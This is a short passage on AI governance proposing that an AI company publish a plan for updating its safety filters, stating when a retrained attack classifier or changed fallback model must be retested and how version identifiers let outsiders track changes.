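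An AI company could write a similar plan for its filters. It might let the company retrain a classifier on newly discovered attacks if the new version still catches the old ones and keeps the false positive rate below a stated limit. It could require separate tests if the company changes the fallback model. The company could then make urgent repairs quickly, and outsiders would know beforehand which results it had to measure again. They would still need version identifiers to tell when the company had made a change.
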